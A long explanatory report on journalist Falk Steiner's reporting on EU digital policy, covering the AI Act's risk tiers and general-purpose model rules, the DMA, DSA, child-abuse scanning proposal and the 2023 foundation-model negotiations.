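# Falk Steiner's reporting on EU digital policy and AI regulation

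## Falk Steiner's career and the law at the centre of the reporting

Falk Steiner is a German journalist who covers digital policy, including data protection, online platforms, telecommunications networks, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Much of Steiner's work concerns the European Union because it now writes many of the digital rules that German companies and authorities have to follow. The main EU law on AI is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The EU institutions negotiated it from 2021 to 2024, and it has taken effect in stages since then.

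### Posts in and outside journalism

Steiner has a background in political science, which he studied in Bonn and Berlin. According to the profile *Falk Steiner* on reframetech.de, he concentrated on the history of political thought, foreign and security affairs, the EU and digital policy. He later spent six years in Berlin as a correspondent for Deutschlandfunk, the national public radio broadcaster, and then became a senior expert for digitalisation at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation that does policy research. According to *Falk Steiner* on bst-europe.eu, he also wrote or edited for Zeit, Spiegel, Tagesspiegel and taz before becoming an editor at Europe.Table, a briefing on EU politics from the Berlin publisher Table.Media.

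Neither profile gives any years, but Table.Media's author archive lists Europe.Table items under Steiner's name from at least 13 September 2021. On 13 October, Steiner welcomed readers to the briefing's 42nd edition. If the briefing came out every working day, the first edition would have appeared in mid-August, so Steiner would have been there at or very near the start.

Steiner has worked for two organisations outside journalism whose interests are relevant to judging his coverage. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) lobbies for consumers and takes companies to court, including large platforms. Brunswick Group is a consultancy that advises companies on dealing with politicians, investors and the press. Their interests are roughly opposed, so it is hard to infer a bias from his CV alone. But his reporting sometimes overlaps directly with their work. On 29 April 2022, he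 covered a European Court of Justice ruling in a case that the vzbv had brought against Facebook over online games, under a headline to the effect that associations may sue over data protection. The article opens with a dry account of the procedure, but readers should know that the plaintiff was his former employer.

Dates for any work by Steiner at heise online, a large German technology news site, or Tagesspiegel Background, a policy briefing from the Tagesspiegel's publisher, remain unconfirmed. No byline or author page has turned up for either. His profile on bst-europe.eu mentions the Tagesspiegel, but this doesn't confirm work for the briefing, which is a separate product from the newspaper. His one firm link to heise is an appearance on *Auslegungssache*, a podcast from its computer magazine c't. In episode 110, listed as *Auslegungssache 129*, he joined Joerg Heidrich and Holger Bleich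 to discuss digital policy before and after the European election of 9 June 2024. This appearance is not evidence that he worked on the news desk. Stored copies of heise articles lack the author's name, so an unsigned story is good evidence about the event it covers but not about Steiner's views.

### Briefings and technology news

A specialist policy briefing is a newsletter for people who follow legislation as part of their job. Tagesspiegel Background (2024), for example, covers digitalisation and AI in a daily e-mail. Das Progressive Zentrum, in *Tagesspiegel Background (Digitalisiation & AI)*, says the briefings summarise, analyse and comment on the latest political developments. The likely readers are ministry officials, parliamentary staff, lobbyists, company lawyers and other journalists. Firm readership figures are missing, but a 2024 issue fits that guess, with a questionnaire asking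 someone from the field who in the "digital scene" had impressed them and what they would do as digital minister. Europe.Table's full name in the profile on bst-europe.eu, "Europe.Table Professional Briefing", also suggests a professional readership.

heise has a much wider range. In a post of 17 October 2026, heise online (2026) listed some of its most-shared recent stories. One was about data protection officials who feared a surveillance state built on money-laundering algorithms. The others were about the end of the leap second, a jailbreak for the latest iPhones and a battery that runs on bacteria. Policy is one subject among many there, and the writing allows for readers who arrive without background. In heise online's *AI Act*, a report on the German law that puts the regulation into practice, there is a short account of what the Bundesnetzagentur (the Federal Network Agency) does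 in telecommunications, post, energy and rail before the article gets to the argument over its new role in AI.

On 2 October 2023, Steiner published an item about the German government's position on general-purpose AI. Within two sentences it refers to the Council's agreed position, the trilogue and "gpAI" without explaining any of them. This is reasonable in a briefing, whose subscribers know the terms and want to learn what is in the government's paper, but an outsider needs to know a fair amount about EU procedure before the reporting makes sense.

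### How much of the work is open to readers

Table.Media's archive contains more than 300 items by Steiner, based on ten items a page and those from September 2021 appearing on page 32. The newest items in the accessible copy date from 24 April 2024 and cover TikTok and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms and search engines. That is about ten items a month. The number of separate articles is somewhat lower, because the archive lists at least one piece twice, a story on Chinese suppliers in German networks dated both 28 and 29 September 2023.

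Most of these items require registration to read past the first few lines. Those lines usually give the date, the subject and the news, but rarely the sources, the caveats or the author's conclusion. The October 2023 item on general-purpose AI breaks off at "the federal government has raised critical", before stating the criticism.

The English text of the archive reads like a rough translation from German, so a single English word is weak evidence of what Steiner meant. What EU officials call the Council's "general approach" appears as its "General Direction", a literal rendering of *Allgemeine Ausrichtung*, and the politicians holding exploratory coalition talks in autumn 2021 are called "explorers". The archive also mixes genres without labelling them. Ten items from 13 to 23 September 2021 include short news reports on TikTok and Facebook, an overview of German ministries, and several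 chatty or indignant pieces that are plainly editorials, one of which still has the working title "09/14/2021_edi". Steiner argues a position in the editorials, while in the news reports he mostly passes on what a commissioner, a ministry or a company said.

### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals for EU laws, and with few exceptions only it may do so. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then each work out their own version.

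In the European Parliament, a lead member called the rapporteur drafts amendments, committees vote on them, and the full Parliament settles the negotiating position. In the Council, civil servants from the member states go through the text line by line, their ambassadors resolve most of the remaining issues, and ministers agree on the general approach. The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany has almost a fifth of that population, so a Berlin ministry's unpublished position paper can be news in Brussels.

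The next stage is the trilogue, a negotiation in which delegations from Parliament, Council and Commission try to merge the versions into one. They work from a four-column table: the Commission's proposal, Parliament's text, the Council's text and an initially empty column for the compromise. The meetings are closed, so the public learns of their progress from leaked drafts and from participants who talk to reporters, which makes a specialist briefing useful at this stage.

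Steiner's report of 24 March 2022 on the Digital Markets Act, a law on the market power of the largest platforms, shows how trilogues usually end. Negotiators reached a deal late in the evening. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, said the law would shape the EU's digital space for twenty years, while Parliament's rapporteur Andreas Schwab admitted that parts of the compromise had been painful for Parliament. According to the headline, advertising was now a matter for the DSA, which was still under negotiation, an example of how a trilogue can move a dispute into another law without resolving it.

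After a trilogue deal, Parliament and Council still have to approve the final text. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state. National parliaments don't have to turn it into domestic law first, but each country has to decide which authorities will enforce it.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act covers companies and public bodies inside and outside the EU if they sell an AI system in the EU or if its use affects people there, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It places duties on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it. The law does not cover private use, systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or research before a product reaches the market.

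Aurin (2025), in *AI-Act Einstieg in die nationale Umsetzung für KMUs*, a Bundesnetzagentur presentation for small and medium-sized firms, describes the law as product regulation with four levels of risk. The level depends on what a system is for:

- Unacceptable risk: the law bans the practice outright. Social scoring and some kinds of biometric surveillance belong here.
- High risk: the system may go on the market, but under the strictest duties short of a ban. Software for recruitment is a standard example.
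- Limited risk: the main duty is openness, for instance telling people that they are dealing with a machine.
- Minimal or no risk: the law demands next to nothing.

Most of the AI Act deals with high-risk systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The provider of such a system has to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, manage the quality of the data and make sure the system keeps logs. According to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a legal analysis of the final compromise, a system in a listed high-risk area is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares a decision that a human then takes. Software that only puts job applications into a uniform format might qualify. The provider makes this judgement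 itself, documents it and enters the system in a public database, but an authority that disagrees can overrule it.

For most high-risk systems, the provider also checks its own compliance, with no outside auditor. Verfassungsblog regards this as the law's weak point, because enforcement then depends entirely on whether supervisors have the staff to check more than the paperwork. The objection is strong, and it explains why politicians have spent so much time on which German authority should supervise and with what resources.

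Large models such as those behind ChatGPT don't fit a scheme that sorts systems by purpose, because they have no single purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for them. During the 2023 negotiations, people mostly called them foundation models, meaning large models on which others build their own systems; the final law uses the term general-purpose AI model. A late dispute arose over whether to regulate them at all, with the German, French and Italian governments resisting binding rules.

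In the end the law set up two classes. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to

1. keep technical documentation for the AI Office, a body within the Commission,
2. give usable information to companies that build on the model,
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and
4. publish a summary of the content used in training.

Providers of free and open-source models must meet only the last two obligations, unless the model is in the upper class, which covers models with systemic risk. The AI Act uses that term for large-scale risks from the most capable models to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

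The law presumes that a model belongs in the upper class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. The Commission can also designate a model by decision. Verfassungsblog objected in early 2024 that the threshold measures computing power when the concern is social impact, and estimated that fewer than a handful of models would cross it. That estimate is now outdated because training runs have become much larger. The objection to measuring computing power is still valid, though the measure has the practical advantage that a provider can calculate it before anyone has used the model.

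Supervision follows the same split. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI systems. In Germany the central authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, which took on the role on 29 July 2026, when the national law, KI-MIG, came into force (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Much of the detail is set out in documents outside the AI Act, including technical standards, Commission guidelines and, for general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice that gives providers one way to meet their duties.

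### From proposal to application

The Commission had presented an AI strategy as early as April 2018, three years before it proposed a law.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's general approach |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's negotiating position |
| 9 December 2023 | Political agreement after the final trilogue |
| 2 February 2024 | Approval of the compromise text by the member states' ambassadors |
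| 13 March 2024 | Vote in Parliament |
| 21 May 2024 | Adoption by the Council |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Start of the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Start of the rules for general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Start of most other rules, under the original plan |
| 2 August 2027 | Full application, under the original plan |

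Parliament approved the law by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Wedel, 2024, *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für KI in der EU*). It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but little changed for companies at first because nearly every duty had its own later starting date. The last two dates in the table no longer hold in full. Further parts of the law took effect at the beginning of August 2026, but the EU had by then postponed other important rules (Bergt, 2026, *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*).

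## Reporting on platform law and German digital policy, 2021 to 2023

AI was one subject among many for Steiner in these years. Table.Media's archive lists ten items under his name from 28 March to 27 April 2022. Only one, on supervising digital companies, mentions the planned AI law in its opening lines. The others cover subjects including copyright filters, data retention, spyware aimed at EU officials and Elon Musk's stake in Twitter.

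Table.Media labels its articles "News" or "Feature", and the features leave more room for the author's assessment. The bluntest opinions are in the editorials, which seem to be the letters to the reader that open each briefing. In October 2021, when a young Green politician was under attack for posts from their teenage years, Steiner called the excitement silly, arguing that older politicians had no such posts to regret only because they were born earlier.

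### Who does what in Berlin

On 23 September 2021, three days before the federal election, Steiner published an overview of which German ministries were focusing on which digital files. It was useful then because EU negotiations on digital laws would continue while the German parties tried to form a coalition, and the outgoing government would set Germany's priorities until a new one took over.

The Social Democrats, Greens and liberal FDP presented their coalition agreement on 24 November. In an analysis published that day, headed "Digital: Departure with Europe" in English, Steiner highlighted the agreement's statement, on page 15, that a digital awakening could "only succeed within a progressive European framework". He treated this as a firm declaration of intent, but was cooler in his letter to readers of the same date, where he noted that such declarations "have yet to become reality".

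The new government then reorganised its ministries. On 9 December Steiner reported that the economics ministry would hand digital responsibilities to a new Ministry for Digital Affairs and Transport, under Volker Wissing of the FDP. The reorganisation ended in April 2022 with an arrangement between the consumer and justice ministries. By 31 August 2022 Wissing had a digital strategy, and Steiner's article on it was headlined "Europe largely absent". Steiner described a "policy of small steps" whose goal was a top-ten place in DESI, an EU index of how digital each country is, and added that the index was controversial. This is the closest Steiner came in these articles to a verdict on the coalition's digital policy, and it is unfavourable when compared with the promise on page 15.

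### The Digital Markets Act and the advertising question

Steiner reported on the trilogue deal over the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in Table.Media's *Table.Briefing* of 25 March 2022. The report is a news item, and nearly all the judgements in it come from politicians. Parliament secured the rule it wanted on data, under which a "gatekeeper", the law's term for a company whose platform other businesses can hardly avoid, may combine a user's data from different sources only with consent. It also got part of what it wanted on messaging services such as WhatsApp, which would have to exchange messages with competitors, but it failed to extend that duty to social networks. Martin Schirdewan of the Left thought it a "big mistake" to limit the law to so few companies, while the Social Democrat René Repasi called the law a "game changer". All three members of Parliament in the report are German, and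 it quotes no companies.

Two details in it are wrong. Steiner put the maximum fine for a repeat offence at 25 percent of worldwide annual turnover, but the European Parliament's *Deal on Digital Markets Act* gives 20 percent, as does the final law. He also wrote that video chats would open up early and group chats within four years. Article 7 of the law allows two years for group chats and four for video calls. Such errors are understandable after a late-night deal, but the law is the better source for the exact terms.

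When the negotiators left personalised advertising to the DSA, France, which then chaired the Council, gave Parliament a political promise that the DSA would ban advertising targeted at minors or based on sensitive data. Three weeks later, in the feature *Not child's play* (2022), Steiner named two issues still open before the final DSA trilogue: "dark patterns", page designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make, and the tracking of minors for advertising, which the French promise had evidently not settled.

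It held in the end. A Parliament statement on the deal, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2022), lists bans on targeting minors and on targeting based on sensitive data. Steiner's colleague Torsten Kleinz still found considerable loopholes in the advertising rules, according to Table.Media. The same page shows that Till Hoppe, not Steiner, wrote the similar preview "DSA: these are the last sticking points".

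### "Censor-ella" and the scanning of messages

Steiner's own views are easiest to see in a feature on child protection in Table.Media's *Table.Briefing* of 11 May 2022. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner for home affairs, wanted a regulation against images of child sexual abuse online, and Steiner had the draft. It worked roughly like this:

1. Each member state would name a coordinating authority, which would work with a new EU Centre on Child Sexual Abuse.
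2. The authority could have a detection order imposed on a hosting or messaging service, obliging it to search its users' content for abuse images. It would be enough that the service was "likely" to be used for spreading them to a significant extent.
3. An order could also cover images nobody had identified before, and attempts to approach children.
4. The service would have to install detection technology that the EU Centre considered suitable.

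Steiner expected the test in the second step to cover almost every major communications provider. He also thought the EU Centre would have very wide powers and be about as hard to control as Europol, the EU's police agency, or Frontex, its border agency.

The draft would also have made internet access providers block websites. Steiner recalled that in 2009 Ursula von der Leyen, now Commission President, was Germany's family minister and campaigned for "stop signs" on the internet. Opponents called her "Zensursula", from *Zensur*, the German for censorship, which appears as "Censor-ella" in the briefing's English headline. The Bundestag passed her law, but the authorities never applied it and the next coalition repealed it. The taunt in the headline comes from Moritz Körner, an FDP member of the European Parliament, but Steiner himself wrote that von der Leyen had argued in 2009 "with demonstrably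 false claims" and that her request was identical to Johansson's.

Judging by Steiner's own account, "identical" goes too far. The new draft required authorities to weigh the interests involved, left the blocking order to a court or an independent authority, and let access providers challenge it. The technique, a secret list of sites to block, had stayed the same. Steiner has good objections to it: past lists that leaked had high error rates, secrecy makes errors hard to find, and users can easily get around the blocks.

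Searching private messages is arguably the larger intrusion, but the article mostly describes that part of the draft and leaves the criticism to Körner and the Pirate Party's Patrick Breyer. Nobody quoted in it defends the plan. Johansson (2022) defended it in a blog post that July, arguing that the proposal would let existing detection continue with more safeguards, and that all detection in the EU would end if the critics got their way. But Steiner expected everybody to welcome one part of the plan, a right for victims to learn when images of them turn up.

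In a September 2021 letter to readers, Steiner had already brought up von der Leyen's 2009 plan to clean up the internet, in a passage about her liking for projects that no one can really oppose.

The conflict Steiner had expected came, and it spread well beyond the FDP and the Pirates. In Table.Media's *CSA regulation* (2023), on 20 October, he reported resistance among the member states and no agreement in sight, and accused Johansson of "questionable methods". Six days later, Table.Media published his report on Parliament's own position, which he called tough, under the headline "all groups against Johansson".

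### Platforms reporting on themselves

Table.Media's *Table.Briefing* of 27 September 2023 carried a feature headlined "Disinformation: reports with limited value". Large platforms had signed a voluntary code in 2022, promising among other things to report every six months on what they did against disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, had left the code in May 2023. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, called the new reports an "important milestone".

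Steiner reported some of the platforms' figures on fake accounts. Meta estimated that four to five percent of its monthly active users worldwide were fake, and said it had acted against about a billion accounts in half a year. TikTok put its share of fakes at 1.1 percent and had removed 5.86 million accounts in the EU, while Microsoft counted 6.7 million fake LinkedIn profiles in the member states. The figures are hard to compare because Meta's are global and TikTok's removals are European, and a low share of fakes could mean that a platform has few of them or that it is bad at finding them.

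The article's main objection is that the Commission had no effective power to check what the companies told it. Jourová herself said one could not rely solely on the providers' data and that independent researchers needed access. She was worried about that weekend's election in Slovakia because six months earlier Facebook had only one fact-checker who knew Slovak. The companies now reported many more, but the Commission largely had to trust their figures, so the headline is fair.

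Steiner also noticed that the DSA required the platforms to give the Commission their reasons for deleting or blocking content on the same day the disinformation reports came out. Disinformation never appeared among those reasons, which he took as a sign of how complicated the rules had become. Its absence doesn't show that the platforms left disinformation up, since they can remove the same post as spam or because it came from a fake account.

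Steiner wrote incorrectly that the companies had produced such reports for the first time. Agence Europe's *With war in Ukraine and upcoming elections, major platforms are stepping up* describes them as the second edition. He also expected the code to become part of the DSA's system, with independent auditors reviewing the platforms' measures, and this happened on 1 July 2025.

### Chinese equipment in mobile networks

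Steiner had been following the dispute over the Chinese supplier Huawei for some time. In August 2022 he covered a study on the risks of Open RAN, which lets operators combine radio equipment from different makers and so depend less on any one of them. In September 2023 the dispute reached the German cabinet. According to Table.Media's *How China is supposed to exit Germany’s critical infrastructure* (2023), the interior ministry wanted much tighter rules for mobile networks and the foreign ministry supported it, but Wissing's digital ministry had reservations. In Steiner's view, the implementation of "de-risking", the policy of reducing dependence on China without cutting ties, was at stake, starting with telecoms companies.

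On 20 September the interior ministry proposed that operators remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by 2026, according to VOI's *These Are European Countries Prohibiting Huawei And ZTE Equipment*. The core, the most sensitive part of the network, manages connections and routes traffic. In July 2024 the government settled with the operators on the end of 2026 for the core, in line with the ministry's proposal, and gave them until the end of 2029 to replace critical management software in the rest of the network. Other EU countries have their own rules, and Ifri (2025), a French institute for international relations, has called for a more coherent and legally binding European framework.

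### How Germany came late to the DSA

Steiner asked early on who would enforce these laws. In March 2022, under the headline "Digital supervisory regime: Pay up, please?", he doubted that the DMA, the DSA and the AI rules would be effective without enforcement, and pointed to the weak record of data protection law. Germany's law for applying the DSA became a good test of that concern.

The Commission supervises the largest platforms under the DSA, while national authorities supervise most of the others. *Vortrag bei re:publica23*, a talk by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, explains that a country may share the work among several authorities, but only one of them, the Digital Services Coordinator, sits on the European board. The coordinator also takes users' complaints. In January 2022, Table.Media's unsigned article *DSA* called it completely unclear who would take on this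 role in Germany.

Wissing's ministry had an answer by August 2023. It sent the other ministries a draft of the *Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz* (DDG), with the Bundesnetzagentur as coordinator. Table.Media's *DSA* (2023), a short item by Steiner, reports immediate and sharp criticism of how the draft divided up the remaining tasks. The cabinet did not take up the bill until 20 December. In a news article that day, Steiner set out what the government had still been arguing about at the beginning of the month:

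- Content. Should federal authorities or the state media authorities check it? In Germany the sixteen states regulate the media, partly to keep the federal government at a distance, so a federal regulator judging posts and videos would touch on their territory.
- Staff. The Federal Office of Justice had enforced the Network Enforcement Act, an older German law on illegal posts, which the DSA largely displaced. What would become of the people who did that work?
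- The size of the Bundesnetzagentur's role. Giving it more than the coordinator's job would have been a step towards a general digital agency.

The English version of the article calls the German bill the "Digital Services Act (DDG)", although the cabinet was deciding only on the national law to accompany the EU regulation.

Steiner opens Table.Media's *DSA* (2023) by saying the bill had come too late for 17 February 2024, the date the DSA would apply to all platforms. The Bundestag first debated the bill on 18 January (Ukrow, 2024, *Parliamentary debate on law implementing Digital Services Act*) and did not pass it until 21 March, so he was right. The DDG came into force on 14 May, and the Bundesnetzagentur (2024) started work as coordinator that day, 87 days late.

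The final law was a compromise. According to Table.Media's *Bundestag approves Digital Services Act* (2024), it set up an independent body inside the Bundesnetzagentur and gave parts of the work to the state media authorities, the data protection commissioner, the federal office for the protection of children and the Federal Criminal Police Office, a list that does not include the Federal Office of Justice. The states had reason to be satisfied, since the Bundestag strengthened the media regulators' powers (Ukrow, 2024, *Bundestag adopts Digital Services Law and strengthens media regulators’ powers*). They also had a practical argument, because in October 2023, while the bill was still stuck in Berlin, the Commission had asked the state media authorities to help it oversee the largest platforms, as Table.Media reported in another item by Steiner.

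In Table.Media's April 2024 feature *Digital Services Act* (2024), Steiner wrote that Germany had "once again taken a little longer" than other countries whose coordinators were already at work. The next day, according to Agence Europe's *Commission calls on six EU Member States to address lack of DSA*, the Commission sent formal letters to six other states, including Poland and Portugal, that had no coordinator or had not given it enough powers.

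Setting up the office took longer still. According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), its president, Klaus Müller, ran the office as acting head until Johannes Heidelberger took over on 1 July 2025. Germany was late again with its supervision law for AI. The states still help supervise platforms. Their media authorities now enforce rules protecting minors within the DSA system, and Medienanstalt NRW's *Europe and Media Regulation* names Tobias Schmid as the joint commissioner who deals with the Bundesnetzagentur and Brussels on their behalf.

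## Reporting on the AI Act negotiations, 2021 to early 2024

Few of Steiner's confirmed articles deal with the AI Act, and the most informative ones appeared within three weeks in September and October 2023. An earlier article, from 29 March 2023, covers a study by the Initiative for Applied Artificial Intelligence, which Bavaria's digital ministry had funded. Steiner reported that the study found the planned law too complex and often unclear, especially in how it classified AI systems as prohibited, high-risk or low-risk. By then legislators had a harder problem, because ChatGPT didn't fit any of those classes.

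### A global panel and an office in Dublin

On 14 September 2023, Steiner reported on Ursula von der Leyen's annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament. In the English headline, she calls for a "global commission" on AI. Her model was the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research, so she meant an expert panel that would advise governments on risks and benefits but have no power to regulate. The German word *Kommission* can mean either an advisory panel or a regulatory body. She also wanted Europe to be a "global pioneer for civil rights in the digital world". The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

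A day later Steiner reported that OpenAI would open its first EU office in Dublin, with staff for legal matters, security and entering the European market. He pointed out that Ireland had plenty of experience with such headquarters. The location affects supervision because, under EU data protection law, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. In his next item, on 18 September, Steiner reported one example, in which the Irish authority had fined TikTok €345 million. The AI Act instead gave supervision of large models to the Commission, so providers can't choose their supervisor through where they set up in the EU.

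### Berlin's two-tier paper

On 2 October Steiner reported that the German government wanted a two-tier system for general-purpose AI. This was news partly because the Council had already settled its position, and its largest member was now asking for more discussion in the middle of the trilogue. Steiner attributed the renewed debate to the arrival of ChatGPT and similar products. He named Google's language model LaMDA, OpenAI's image generator Dall-E and Luminous, a family of language models from the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha. With Aleph Alpha, Germany had a developer of its own to consider.

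The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ministers approved a text that officials had drafted before the public had used the product. The text already covered general-purpose AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the French presidency of the Council had added some duties for general-purpose AI that might be used in a high-risk system, and the Czech presidency then proposed that such AI should meet all the high-risk duties. In June 2023, Parliament instead added Article 28b, which introduced the term "foundation model" and imposed duties on these models whatever their risk category.

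Germany accepted the Council position only with a written statement reserving the right to seek further changes, according to a Bundestag paper that is very critical of the government. According to the same paper, Volker Wissing, the digital minister, had warned since January 2023 against a law based mainly on bans.

It is unclear where the German government wanted to draw the line between the two tiers. It may have been based on the developer's size. The Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* records an October 2023 debate on a motion to limit documentation duties for foundation models to very large developers, just as the DSA puts extra duties on very large platforms. But a motion from members of parliament is weak evidence of what the ministries wanted.

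Seven weeks after Steiner's report, Germany signed a paper rejecting any statutory rules for foundation models. This looks like a reversal, but it may be a smaller one than it seems, because Steiner wrote about general-purpose AI *systems*, meaning usable products such as ChatGPT, while the later paper was about the *models* inside them. A government could consistently want two tiers of rules for the products and no law for the models. If the October paper did cover models, Germany abandoned a position close to the final outcome about three weeks before the EU agreed on it.

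### Who covered the rest of the talks

Table.Media's archive lists thirty items by Steiner from 6 October 2023 to 17 January 2024, and none is about the AI Act. They deal mostly with the DSA, the proposed regulation on child abuse images and the European Media Freedom Act. On 1 December, less than a week before the decisive AI trilogue began, he reported a trilogue deal on the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for networked devices.

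Corinna Visser covered the AI negotiations. Table.Media's *Künstliche Intelligenz-Verordnung* (2023), a page listing articles by topic, credits her with the reports from the end of October to the end of November. A later version of the page, *Künstliche-Intelligenz-Verordnung*, also credits her with the December trilogue news and a January feature on the threat to the deal. Some stored copies of these articles omit her name, so they could easily be misattributed to Steiner, who is better known for covering EU digital policy.

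Table.Media published an unsigned feature on the agreement on 10 December, but it does not appear in Steiner's archive. No heise article on the deal with his byline has been found either, so his view of the compromise is unknown.

### From tiers to deadlock

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the member states. It proposed tiers, with stricter criteria and rules for "high-impact" foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Spain also wanted a rule for the supply chain. If a provider licensed its general-purpose AI to a company that used it for a high-risk purpose, the provider would have to name possible high-risk uses and give that company the information it needed to comply, as Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) explains.

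Companies criticized the tiers from the start. In a position paper that the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory published, Google (2023) warned of overlapping layers of duties and poorly defined thresholds that "might not be the best proxies for measuring risk". Google wanted to drop the tier for "general purpose systems at scale" because it overlapped with the rules for "very capable foundation models".

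The negotiators nevertheless seemed close to agreeing on tiers at the trilogue of 24 October, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Then some of the larger member states tried to withdraw the approach. A technical meeting on the subject collapsed on 10 November when Parliament's representatives walked out together because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate, as Visser reported for Table.Media. Taylor Wessing dates the setback to 9 November and places it in the Council's telecommunications working group, where several delegations opposed regulating foundation models at all, which would have made it hard for Spain to negotiate over tiers.

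On 17 November Visser reported that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose two-tier regulation. Three days later she reported on a joint paper in which Germany, France and Italy rejected statutory rules for foundation models and proposed, for the time being, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. Although the proposal called this self-regulation mandatory, companies would face no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them later if companies kept breaking their codes.

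Visser wrote on 21 November that a qualified majority for statutory rules was no longer in sight. The three countries could not block a decision on their own, however. They have about 47 percent of the EU's population, well above the 35 percent needed, but a blocking minority must also include at least four member states. They needed one more government, which was probably not difficult to find, since several had objected to the tiers.

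Parliament rejected the paper. Its shadow rapporteurs, the members who negotiate for the other political groups, cancelled a meeting on 20 November to consider their position, according to Table.Media. Spain thanked the three governments for their contribution and said it would keep working towards an agreement. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that another technical meeting on 27 November brought no progress. The final trilogue remained scheduled for 6 December.

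### Should the law regulate models or products?

The three governments preferred to regulate an AI system by what people use it for. A language model can help write a birthday speech or rank job applicants, and only the second use is high-risk. On this view, the law should not put duties on the model itself, because most of its uses are harmless. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, from the International Bar Association, uses a telecoms analogy to describe the opposing view that a foundation model is a kind of wholesale component and the law should cover the whole production chain.

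The governments also wanted to protect European developers, above all Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral, a Paris start-up founded only in April 2023. Compliance costs money however few customers a company has, so the same documentation duty burdens a start-up more than Google. Heavy rules could leave Europe buying American models. This concern is real and justifies light duties for small developers, which tiered rules can provide, but not an exemption for the largest ones.

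The main argument for regulating models is that their developers have information that companies using the models lack. Suppose a small company buys access to a model and builds recruitment software on it. The company must manage the risk of discrimination, but it did not choose the training data and can't inspect them. If the law covers only the finished product, the small company has all the duties, even though only the model's developer can investigate a fault. A thousand companies building on the same model would each have to test for the same faults. That would hurt European firms too, because far more of them build on models than train their own.

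On 30 November, Germany's data protection authorities also came out against self-regulation, according to Table.Media. They argued that legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies, and wanted the law to set requirements for everyone involved, including manufacturers. Two days earlier, AI experts had warned the German government in a letter that a law that did not cover foundation models would count as a "historic failure", Bareis writes in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*. Bareis called the three governments' plan "regulation-washing".

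The title of that essay blames the big American companies for the deadlock. Google lobbied against the tiers, and some of its objections resemble those of the three governments. But Berlin and Paris also had national companies to protect, and their own industry federations were pressing for the same thing, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Google influenced them. Mistral's position became more awkward in February 2024, when the company, which politicians had presented as Europe's answer to American technology, announced that Microsoft would invest in it and sell its models through Microsoft's cloud.

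In Visser's interview of 24 November, the AI policy expert Daniel Privitera proposed a solution that the headline summed up as strict rules for only the most powerful models. This deals with most of the worry about start-ups but not with Google's complaint about thresholds, since any number used to separate powerful models from the rest will be somewhat arbitrary.

### The December compromise

The last trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) noted in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that foundation models were only one of the disputes, alongside police use of AI and who would enforce the law. Visser reported for Table.Media that the negotiators took a break after 22 hours. They resumed on Friday morning and reached a deal late that night.

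They broadly followed Spain on foundation models, with basic duties for all providers. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*, an early summary by a law firm, explains that website owners and publishers can reserve their works against automated data mining, and that the copyright duty would require model developers to respect this. The firm expected problems with the duty to summarise training data, because a company can't easily reconstruct the data sources for a model it has already trained.

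Early accounts differ from the final law in some details. For example, Hogan Lovells expected open-source models to be generally exempt from the transparency duties, but the adopted text exempts them only partially.

The most powerful models got extra duties because of their systemic risk. JD Supra's *Monthly notes on digital technology and law* mentions reporting on those risks, cybersecurity and environmental standards. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes the new approach in its subtitle as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk. How strict the rules are for these models depends on their capabilities and reach, even before anyone has decided how to use them.

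The computing threshold for this class is 10^25 operations. Hogan Lovells correctly gives the number as ten septillion but wrongly adds "per second". The threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training, however long that takes. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach it in about 29 days. All the world's AI chips together could not perform 10^25 operations in one second.

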